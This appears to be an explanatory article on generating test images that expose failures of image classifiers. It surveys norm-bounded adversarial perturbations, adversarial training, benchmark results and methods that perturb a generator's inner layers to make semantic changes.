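# Generating test images that reveal failures of vision models beyond small pixel changes

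## Test images, correct labels and image generators

Test image generation means making new pictures to find ones that a computer vision model, called the model under test, gets wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large standard benchmark of labelled photographs. For more than a decade, researchers have tested classifiers mainly by changing the pixels of a known picture by amounts too small for a person to notice. Newer methods use image generators, text-guided editing and 3D rendering to make semantic changes, meaning changes to something a person can name, such as an object's pose, its colour or the weather around it. These methods can reveal failures that tiny pixel changes cannot, but they also make it harder to know the right answer for the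 new picture.

### What a classifier returns

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network uses them to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest value, here cat, and that value usually serves as the model's confidence.

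A prediction can be confident and wrong. Deployed systems often accept confident predictions automatically, so these errors go unnoticed. Shin and Kim (2026) set out to reduce this problem in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Softmax also assigns no probability to "none of these", because the values for the available classes add up to one whatever the picture shows. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until a classifier gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. Some of the resulting images classified as cats still look like noise to a person.

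### Held-out test sets and distribution shift

Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled pictures that they set aside before training. Accuracy on this held-out test set, the share of pictures the model labels correctly, shows whether the model has done more than memorize its training pictures. But the training and test pictures come from the same source, so Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that the test measures performance only on data from that source.

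Models are often used on images that differ from the ones they were trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift. A hospital creates one when it buys a new scanner, for example. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) includes experiments in which X-ray classifiers trained on images from one scanner had to classify images from another.

The drop in accuracy can be large. *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports results for classifiers with a common design, ResNet-50, trained on 500 real photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They correctly labelled 77.1% of held-out pictures and 66.1% of those in ImageNet-V2, a new set that other researchers collected using ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy was 30.8% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, 21.1% on sketches, and 4.3% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A result overstates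 the effect of an ordinary shift, because that set contains only photographs that an earlier classifier had got wrong. The eleven-point drop on ImageNet-V2 is perhaps more informative, because nobody had tried to make those pictures hard.

Collecting and labelling new photographs for every condition a model might meet is slow and expensive. A program can generate as many test images as needed, but no one has checked their labels.

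### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. If a function should square its input, for example, the tester can multiply the input by itself and compare the results. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe how often no such check exists, so that a person has to judge each output by hand. Here the oracle problem means the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a newly made test input. The problem is acute for image classifiers, which people train precisely because they cannot write down a rule for which grids of pixels show a dog. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) observe in *Machine Learning Testing* that much of the literature on testing such systems consists of attempts to get around this difficulty.

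Most test generators get around it in the same way, which Dunn and colleagues write out formally:

1. Take a seed *x*, a starting image that has a known label *y* and that the model under test classifies correctly.
2. Apply a change *t(x, p)*, where *p* stands for the settings of the change.
3. Put a limit on *p* that is meant to keep the label, so that any image within the limit still counts as a *y*.
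4. Search for a *p* within the limit for which the model's predicted class is something other than *y*.

If *t* adds fog to a street scene, *p* is the density of the fog, and the limit is the highest density at which a person can still see the car. The seed's known label replaces an oracle, so nobody needs to look at the new image.

If the limit is loose, the search can turn the picture into something else, and the tester will then record an error even though the model may be right. A tight limit keeps the label correct but rules out most of the changes that a tester would like to try.

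### Pixel changes, norms and adversarial training

In the most common version of the scheme, *p* is a list of small numbers, one for each number in the image, and *t* adds them to the image, so *t(x, p) = x + p*. The limit applies to the size of *p*, which researchers mostly measure with one of two norms. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²). The L-infinity norm is the largest value in *p*, ignoring sign. A change whose norm stays at or below a fixed number epsilon (ε) is a norm-bounded perturbation.

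An example from *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) shows how the norms relate. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity limit of 3/255 lets each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 image change by up to three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If all of them change by that much, the L2 norm is about 4.6. A change of about the same L2 size could instead turn six pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Because the two limits allow very different images, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the value of epsilon as part of the definition of robustness. It also warns that neither norm matches human perception perfectly.

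An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within such a limit, to make the model wrong. In the notation of *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the perturbation has norm at most ε and the predicted class differs from the correct label *y*. A targeted attack must also produce one particular wrong class. To find such a perturbation, an attacker computes how the model's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) changes with each pixel value. The attacker then moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, brings the result back within the limit if necessary, and repeats the process.

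Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training process. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find, for each training picture, the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer problem is to choose the model's parameters to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the pictures. In practice, the model trains on attacked pictures with their original labels, and the attacks are recomputed as the model changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the paper's network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried. An ordinarily trained network tested by Salvatore and colleagues scored 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 0% under attack. Accuracies measured under attack are upper bounds, because a better attack may find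 perturbations that the known ones miss. From here on, "pixel-robust model" means a model adversarially trained against norm-bounded perturbations.

### How generators make images

A generator is a trained network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The space of all such codes is the latent space. Most codes near the middle of a good latent space produce a recognisable picture, whereas most random grids of pixels look like static. A small change to such a code can alter style, pose or colour, which would take thousands of coordinated changes in the pixels. The three main kinds of generator differ in how they learn to turn codes into pictures.

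A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a mean and a variance for each number in a code. The program draws a random code from the distribution these define, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture while pushing the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that the random draw makes the latent space, the space of possible codes, smooth, so neighbouring codes give similar pictures. After training, the decoder can generate new pictures from random codes without the encoder.

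A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks and has no encoder. The generator turns random codes into pictures, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is generated or a real photograph. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. During training, the discriminator gets better at detecting fakes and the generator gets better at producing fakes that pass. GAN pictures often look more realistic than those of a VAE, but the training is unstable and sometimes ends in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of pictures. A conditional GAN also takes a class label as input, so a user can request a castle or a pizza.

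To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a picture over many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise, or the clean picture, at each step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. The repeated steps make diffusion slower than a VAE or a GAN, which needs a single pass, but they give the user many chances to steer the image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion as state of the art on many generative tasks. Many current systems save time by running the noise steps on a compressed code, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. They also accept a written prompt that guides each step.

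All three generators fit the scheme of seed, change and limit, with *p* as a change to the latent code and the limit as how far the code may move. They differ in how reliable the seed labels are. With a VAE, Maryam and colleagues encode a real test image that already has a label. With a GAN or a diffusion model, they draw a random code, request a class, and assume the generator drew that class. Their program drops a seed if the model under test assigns it a different class. This removes some badly drawn seeds, but it relies on the model whose errors they are looking for, so it would also discard correctly drawn seeds that the model misclassifies.

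### Validity, label preservation and realism

Since the limit on *p* is only a guess about what people will see, a misclassified test image may not reveal a fault in the model. Maryam and colleagues show three images that a digit classifier got wrong. Only one of them, a recognisable 9 made from a 9, counts against the classifier. Another is a clear digit that no longer matches its seed, and the third is not a digit.

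Conventional programs can often reject a meaningless input, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number. An image classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) give the example of an animal classifier that returns the name of an animal for a picture of a car. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. The car picture is invalid by this definition, so the classifier's answer is not evidence of a fault in recognising animals.

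The change must also preserve the label, meaning that people would still give the changed image the label of its seed. Suppose a generator starts from a handwritten 5 and closes its lower curve until it looks like a 6. The image is valid because anyone can read it, and a classifier that returns "6" is correct. But a test program that relies on the seed's label will report an error.

Realism, the degree to which an image looks like a photograph, is separate from validity. A cartoon dog is unrealistic, but people recognise it as a dog, so by Riccio and Tonella's definition it is a valid input for an animal classifier. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, call stylised or cartoon-like pictures arguably invalid as tests, although Riccio co-wrote both papers. They ask people to judge label preservation and realism separately,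 and also record how often people cannot decide whether the original label still applies. The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A cartoon dog is a reasonable test for a program that sorts pictures from the web, but less so for a farm camera. Treating realism and validity separately allows for both views, and validity here has Riccio and Tonella's meaning.

A true failure is a misclassified test image that is valid and label-preserving. The image need not be realistic, but its realism affects how likely the failure is to occur when the model is in use.

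### Two research communities

Work on these questions comes from two fields that test models for different purposes. One of them, adversarial machine learning, grew out of security. Mądry and colleagues first specify every change an attacker may make to an image, then seek a model that withstands all of them, since only that would be a guarantee. By this standard, a single successful perturbation refutes a claim of robustness, however unlikely it is to arise by accident.

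Software testers look for differences between what a system does and what its users require. In the workflow that Zhang and colleagues describe, a failed test leads to a bug report, which should help developers reproduce, locate and repair the fault. Test inputs therefore need to resemble those the system will receive in use. So Riccio and Tonella regard pixel-level perturbation as more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such images are unlikely to occur by chance unless the camera is broken.

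## What small pixel changes can and cannot reveal

Norm-bounded tests check for one kind of failure, in which a model's answer changes although the image has barely changed. Most of their advantages over the alternatives come from the limit on the size of the change, but this limit also excludes nearly every change that a person would describe in words.

### The case for a fixed limit

When epsilon is small, the seed's label almost certainly still applies to every image within that limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

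The limit also makes the worst case precise, since either some image within it fools the model or none does, and sometimes a proof can settle which. In one common method, a program works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take for any image within the limit. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which drops the norm limit, acknowledges that this makes it unclear how to define a provable defence and difficult to compare the strength of attacks fairly.

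Models are easy to compare when they are tested with the same limit on pixel changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the model's internal calculations while others use only its outputs. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the best model classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack and 93.68% of unaltered images. Its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack, compared with 46% in the original paper. The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table date from 2024.

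Scores are lower when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs, the best model on RobustBench keeps 42.66% accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports training a very large network on web-scale image data. The network beat the previous records by 11.4 percentage points for L-infinity perturbations, 14.2 for L2 and 12.9 for L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

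These scores can still fall when someone finds a better attack. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Proving robustness removes this risk but greatly reduces accuracy. The one entry described as verifiably robust classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Its proven accuracy is 32.24%, compared with 32.64% under attack.

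### Distances between pictures

A norm does not depend on what a change depicts. If *n* values each change by *d*, the L2 distance is *d*√*n*. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1, this gives the following results.

| Change | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| Every value changes by 16/255 | 24.3 | 0.063 |
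| A black-and-white edge running the full height of the picture moves sideways by one pixel | 25.9 | 1 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.1 |
| A patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes by 0.5 in all three colours | 43.3 | 0.5 |

Dunn and colleagues give 3 as the usual maximum L2 distance for ImageNet and 16/255 as a typical L-infinity limit, although one of the pixel-robust models they use was trained at 4/255. An L2 limit of 3 allows a change of about two of the 255 brightness steps across the whole picture, or a change of 0.5 in each colour for twelve pixels. Suppose a dog the size of the patch in the table moves to another part of a lawn, and its fur differs from the grass by 0.5. Pixel values change both where the dog was and where it is now, so the L2 distance is about 61, but the picture still clearly shows a dog. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting most pictures by one pixel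 is also a large change under any of these norms, though a viewer would hardly notice it.

Raising the limit enough to permit the uniform brightening in the table can also permit a different object, so the tester could no longer rely on the seed's label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. In a second photograph, a strawberry replaces a hermit crab at a distance of 22, the figure that Dunn and colleagues cite. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. The L-infinity norm has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a perturbation of 16/255, at the upper end of the usual range, made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and ImageNet has classes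 for both cats and shower curtains. At that size, the label is a little less secure than the case for norm-bounded tests assumes.

L2 distances are comparable only between pictures of the same size. Enlarging a picture from 224 to 512 pixels a side multiplies the number of values by 5.2 and the L2 distance of the same visible change by about 2.3. The paper by Tramèr and colleagues gives no image size for the goldfinch and the crab, so the distances for those two pictures are only a rough guide. Dunn and colleagues compare changes in generated pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with the limit of 3, which comes from models that take smaller pictures. A fairer limit would be about 6.9. Norm-bounded tests would still miss the patch change in the table, which would measure about 99 at the larger size.

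A better distance would put every picture with the seed's label closer to the seed than any picture with another label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the original classification task. Anyone who had one could take one labelled picture from each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest, which would be a perfect classifier that could replace the model being tested.

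### Failures of invariance

In an invariance failure, the true label changes but the model's prediction does not, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A test program that relies on the seed image's label cannot detect this failure because it counts the unchanged prediction as a success.

Avoiding one of the two failures requires a larger epsilon, and avoiding the other requires a smaller one. Each picture has a smallest perturbation that changes its true class. If a model resists only perturbations smaller than this, larger harmless changes may still fool it. If it also resists larger ones, its prediction will stay the same after at least one change that should alter it. Since no norm matches human judgement, no value of epsilon avoids both failures.

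Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which researchers had made models resist large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits to find a close match. It then moved the test image's pixel values towards the match as far as the limit allowed. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 digits. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the same limit, 88% changed label.

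The team then used these images to test a model with a proof of robustness, trained by the same method as the verified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. The proof guarantees at least 87% accuracy under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees accuracy on the original labels, many of which no longer applied.

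Adversarial training made networks more likely to miss changes that led people to relabel an image. On images relabelled after pixel changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit never did. Agreement fell as the training limit grew. The ordinary network also disagreed with people on most of these images, so adversarial training explains only part of the failure.

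A model can be this insensitive and still score well on held-out digits because MNIST's digits are so uniform. They are centred and cleaned up, which makes some crude features more reliable than they would be elsewhere. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and remains one under perturbations of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also rotating and shifting the training images, which breaks some of these regularities, but models trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than the ordinary model.

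The danger is smaller for photographs at present, since 0.4 is more than six times the usual upper limit of 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues expect the danger to grow as models become more robust. They mention attempts to train CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 32/255. Other researchers had already turned pictures of one class into another within that limit.

### Attackers with other options

Gilmer and colleagues accept that small perturbations are a reasonable subject for basic research, but they dispute that resisting them makes a system more secure. They found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only within a norm limit. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep the altered picture indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

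Real attackers usually have easier options than small pixel changes. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can evade software that recognises the broadcast by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the lower quality. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works better against any defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

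The test set attack was a stronger objection in 2018 than it is now. On RobustBench, the network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.14% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 94.78% for an ordinarily trained network. The current leader's accuracy is about one percentage point below the ordinary network's. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, also disagreed with its emphasis on overall error in a separate passage. He argued that, for security, it matters more whether an error is easy to find and repeat, and small perturbations produce such errors very reliably.

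Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on an MNIST model, trained by Mądry and colleagues, that nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from a stroke, so each digit stayed easy to read. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, they drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle. The median number of attempts before an error was six. The background changes were so large that a norm limit wide enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so better defences within the usual rules would be unlikely to stop them.

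The argument applies to accidents as well as attacks, because changes in weather, camera angle and object position can also alter an image by more than a norm limit allows. Gilmer and colleagues cite a study in which moving an object around the background of a scene sometimes caused a detector to miss or mislabel other objects.

### A contest without a limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm limit, in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. A defender's model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers had full access to the model and could submit any picture. If every human judge agreed that a picture clearly showed a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the reverse, the model was considered broken. The first model to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

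The rules solve the oracle problem by paying people to look at every submitted picture. A picture counts only if their judgement is unanimous, which removes ambiguous ones, so each recorded failure is a true failure in the sense used here. A model may abstain on strange inputs, but it must reach 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary pictures, so it cannot abstain on everything.

The warm-up before the contest tested models against fixed attacks: two kinds of norm-bounded perturbation and a search over rotations and shifts. The organisers later added common corruptions such as noise and blur. The project's GitHub page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the scores, which count only the 80% of pictures on which each model was most confident. In January 2019, an entry based on TRADES, the form of adversarial training introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between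 Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), scored 95% or more on every attack. A December 2019 entry scored 100% on all of them.

The contest itself appears never to have started. According to an April 2020 status note reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the December entry and preparing the launch. The project's files last changed on 17 September 2020, a date still given in Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples*, which was updated in December 2025. The perfect score therefore shows that a model can withstand several known attacks on an easy two-class task, but it remains unknown whether the model would have withstood attackers free to choose any picture.

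### Rotation, colour and fog

A simpler way to make changes larger than the norm limit allows is to write a program for one kind of change, such as rotating the image, shifting its colours or adding artificial fog. Each kind has only one or a few settings, such as an angle or a shift in hue, so a tester can often try a grid of values covering the whole range, which is impossible with 150,528 separate pixel values.

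Several benchmarks apply such changes to standard test sets. The best known, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), adds effects such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet pictures. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) lists similar collections for traffic signs, handwritten digits and city streets. RobustBench keeps a separate ranking for corruptions of this kind. Like any fixed test, these collections become less useful as developers tune their models to them. RobustBench's documentation, in a copy held by Ecosyste.ms, warns that some models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C and offers a newer set with more realistic corruptions as a check.

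### Whether pixel robustness carries over

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two colleagues originally meant norm-bounded perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would also work for other kinds of change. If it did, the narrowness of the tests would matter much less.

On MNIST, robustness to perturbations within one limit carries over poorly to larger limits and other norms. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 kept 92% accuracy at that limit but 7% at 0.4. Its accuracy was 0% when the attacker could instead rewrite up to 25 pixels completely. On ImageNet, how well robustness carries over between norms depends partly on the network's design. Singh, Croce and Hein trained classifiers against L-infinity perturbations and tested them against L1 and L2 perturbations, which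 were not used in training. Networks that begin with convolutions, which scan the image with small overlapping filters, withstood the new attacks better than networks that begin by cutting the image into separate patches.

The warm-up for the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* challenge tested models against both norm-bounded attacks and rotations and shifts. On a two-digit version of MNIST, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 19.6% against one of the norm-bounded attacks, where an undefended network scored 0%. Both scored 0% when the attacker could rotate and shift the digits. The gap was reversed on the bird-or-bicycle task, where an ordinary network trained on ImageNet kept 92.2% accuracy under rotations and shifts and 99.2% under common corruptions, but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two norm-bounded attacks. Resistance to one kind of change is evidently a poor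 predictor of resistance to the other, although the December 2019 entry shows that a model can have both.

Adversarial training makes models less robust to some corruptions. Dunn and colleagues (2020) report that Yin and colleagues (2019) found pixel-robust models performed worse than ordinary ones on images overlaid with artificial fog or certain wave patterns. Fog is a low-frequency change, meaning it alters brightness gradually across large areas, whereas pixel noise varies sharply from one pixel to the next. A model that has learned to ignore fine detail has to rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, so changes to those patterns are more likely to mislead it. This would also fit the main result of Dunn and colleagues' paper, that pixel-robust models do worse on coarse changes made with a generator.

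Kang and colleagues (2019) tested models against types of attack absent from their training, and other researchers cite the work for opposite conclusions. Tramèr and colleagues list it among studies in which robustness to one norm reduced robustness to other small perturbations. RobustBench cites it as evidence that norm-bounded training helps against unseen perturbations. Both conclusions can be true if the effect depends on how closely the new attack resembles the one used in training, as the results for fog and for different norms also suggest. A good score on a norm-bounded test is therefore weak evidence about how a model will handle changes that look very different from pixel noise, or photographs from a new source.

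### Changes that ignore the picture

Rotation and fog are not bound by the norm limit, but the program applies them in the same way whatever the picture shows, so a change that preserves one picture's label can make another's wrong. Shifting yellow towards orange may turn a lemon into an orange while a taxi remains a taxi, and the same half-turn that leaves a bicycle recognisable makes a 6 into a 9. A range of settings that is safe for every picture has to be narrow enough for the one whose label changes most easily, which makes it narrower than necessary for the rest.

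Using programs that edit pixels directly also limits what the tests can find. Dunn and colleagues point out that no such program could replace the snow behind an animal with grass, or make a dog stick out its tongue. To change the colour of dogs' fur this way, a tester would need a separate edit for every photograph, because the fur occupies different pixels each time. A classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves could pass every test of rotation, blur and fog.

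Such changes are context-sensitive perturbations, meaning they depend on what the image shows. The 2020 paper by Dunn and colleagues gives the example of lengthening a table by darkening a connected region of pixels. Almost any other change of the same size to the same pixels would look like noise or a stain. To find the change that lengthens the table, a program needs some representation of where the table is, which way it extends and what the floor beside it looks like.

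## Changing an image through the inner layers of a generator

A trained image generator contains such a representation, because its early layers set the rough layout of a scene and its later layers fill in the detail. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues changed the numbers inside a generator as it produced a picture, then measured how large a change ordinary and pixel-robust classifiers could withstand. The pixel-robust models did better on changes to fine texture and worse on changes to the scene's broad layout.

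### Perturbations at every layer

A generator is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced, called activations, and computes new ones from them. For a generator with *n* layers and a latent code *z*, the picture is

g(z) = gₙ( … g₂(g₁(z)) … )

Most earlier methods that used generators to fool classifiers searched only for a suitable *z*. Dunn and colleagues add a perturbation to the code and to the output of every layer:

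a₀ = z + p₀, and then aᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ for each layer *i* from 1 to *n*

The last result, aₙ, is the new picture. If every *p* is zero, the picture is the seed. If only pₙ differs from zero, the method is ordinary pixel perturbation.

Activations vary in scale, even within a layer. If one usually lies between −1 and 1 and another between −0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.5 changes the first moderately but pushes the second far outside its normal range. The researchers therefore measured each activation's standard deviation and multiplied its perturbation by that value, so one unit of *p* always means one standard deviation of the activation it affects.

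The effect of a perturbation depends on the layer because generators build images up from small grids. Dunn and colleagues generated faces with a Progressive GAN, which starts with a 4 by 4 grid and doubles its width and height seven times to reach 512 by 512 pixels. A change at one position of the first grid therefore affects a block of at least 128 by 128 pixels, while a change at one position of the 256 by 256 grid affects a block of two by two pixels and a narrow border around it. Later layers also process any earlier change together with the rest of the scene, so a new outcrop of rock gets edges and shading that fit. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bau and colleagues, which found that early layers of a GAN mostly encode objects and later ones encode materials, edges and colours.

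In one example, the seed is a generated picture of a volcano. Perturbations at all layers produce a new picture that still shows a volcano, but a classifier labels it a goldfish. The coarse changes include a darker sky, an eruption of lava and a new rocky outcrop in the foreground. The fine ones include a slightly flatter slope and different textures in the trees, rocks and cloud.

In 2019, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* altered two sets of internal variables in StyleGAN, a generator that receives separate style settings at each layer. One set is those style settings, and the other is noise added to the output of the convolutional layers. In pictures of bedrooms, the style settings of the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, those of the middle layers select the furniture, and those of the bottom layers determine colours and materials. Because of this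 earlier work, it is true only in a narrow sense that the 2020 method of Dunn and colleagues was, as they describe it, the first to perturb a generator's activations and not just its input. The 2020 method needs no special style or noise inputs, so it also works with other kinds of generator.

### The search for a wrong answer

Each search begins with a class, a random latent code and a randomly chosen wrong class *t*, the target. The program tries to minimise the loss

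max_j f_j(x) − f_t(x)

where f_j(x) is the classifier's output for class *j*. The loss is zero when the target has the highest output and positive otherwise. Because the generator and the classifier are both differentiable, the program can calculate how each perturbation affects the loss. It updates them with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each variable.

Without a limit, the search could replace the volcano with a real goldfish. The program therefore joins all the perturbations into one long vector and caps its L2 norm at a limit *c*, which starts at 1. After each step, it scales the vector down if its norm exceeds *c*, then raises *c* to 1.03*c* + 0.1. The limit reaches about 16 after 50 steps and 80 after 100. The size of the perturbation that first produces the target class measures robustness, and larger values mean a more robust classifier. A typical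 search took around 100 steps and a minute on one graphics processor.

Because the limit keeps rising, a perturbation may change what the picture shows, so five people judged the images. They could say that an image showed the intended class, showed something else, was unclear or was meaningless. If most rejected the seed, the researchers discarded it. Otherwise, the judges who had accepted the seed voted on the perturbed image. The main results count a perturbation that changed the class as a failed search, so the remaining errors are true failures of the vision model, at least by majority vote.

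For testers who cannot pay judges, the paper suggests a fixed maximum perturbation instead, with the usual trade-off between wrong labels and missed errors.

### Four classifiers, three depths

The main experiment used BigGAN, a conditional GAN trained on ImageNet, to make pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. Dunn and colleagues tested four classifiers:

- EfficientNet-B4, an ordinary model with 85.16% accuracy on ImageNet
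- an ordinary ResNet-50, with 76.15%
- a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L2 perturbations, with 57.90%
- a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, with 55.45%

The 2020 paper gives the L2 model's training limit as 0.3, but the 2021 paper by Dunn and colleagues gives 3 for what appears to be the same model. The 0.3 must be a misprint. The model comes from MadryLab's *robustness* software library, whose documentation lists only one ImageNet model for L2 perturbations. That model had a training limit of 3.0 and scores 57.90% on unaltered pictures and 35.16% under attacks of size 3.0, the same two scores that the 2020 paper reports. A limit of 0.3 would have made this a very mild case of adversarial training, whereas 3 is the usual limit for ImageNet.

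The researchers divided BigGAN's 18 layers into three groups of six and ran separate searches on each group and on all 18 together. On average, each combination of classifier and layers used 192 seeds, of which the judges rejected 53. The table gives the mean size of the perturbation that produced the target class.

| Classifier | All 18 layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
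| ResNet-50, pixel-robust (L2) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-robust (L-infinity) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because the groups contain different numbers of activations and the same norm can mean a different visible change in each. In the last six layers, the pixel-robust models withstood perturbations at least four times as large as EfficientNet did and 14 times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did. The paper's text describes their values as lower, evidently by mistake, since it then concludes that they are more robust. In the first six layers, the ordinary models withstood perturbations about three times as large as the pixel-robust ones did.

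Adversarial training was harmful only for the coarse changes. When the search changed the middle layers, the pixel-robust models did about as well as EfficientNet and five times better than the ordinary ResNet-50. When it could change every layer, they again matched EfficientNet and did far better than the ordinary ResNet-50, but the search still succeeded on more than 80% of the seeds for each of the four classifiers.

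### An explanation, and a weaker result on digits

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary classifiers depend mainly on fine features such as texture. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifts a model towards coarse features, as the results for fog also suggested. But some coarse features are unreliable too. For example, a background's colour may predict the object in front of it throughout training, even under pixel attacks, but not when the model is in use. A model that relies more on such features will be easier to mislead by changing them.

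If this is right, the ordinary models' resistance to coarse changes is not entirely a strength. A classifier that recognises a volcano by the texture of its rock may keep its answer when the outline changes because it makes little use of outlines. It might also keep its answer when changing the outline turns the object into something else, an invariance failure that the 2020 experiment could not detect.

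The trade-off did not appear on MNIST. For this test, Dunn and colleagues used a small generator and two digit classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 0.3. The adversarially trained model withstood larger perturbations in the last four layers, as on ImageNet. In the first four layers, the two models' results were almost identical.

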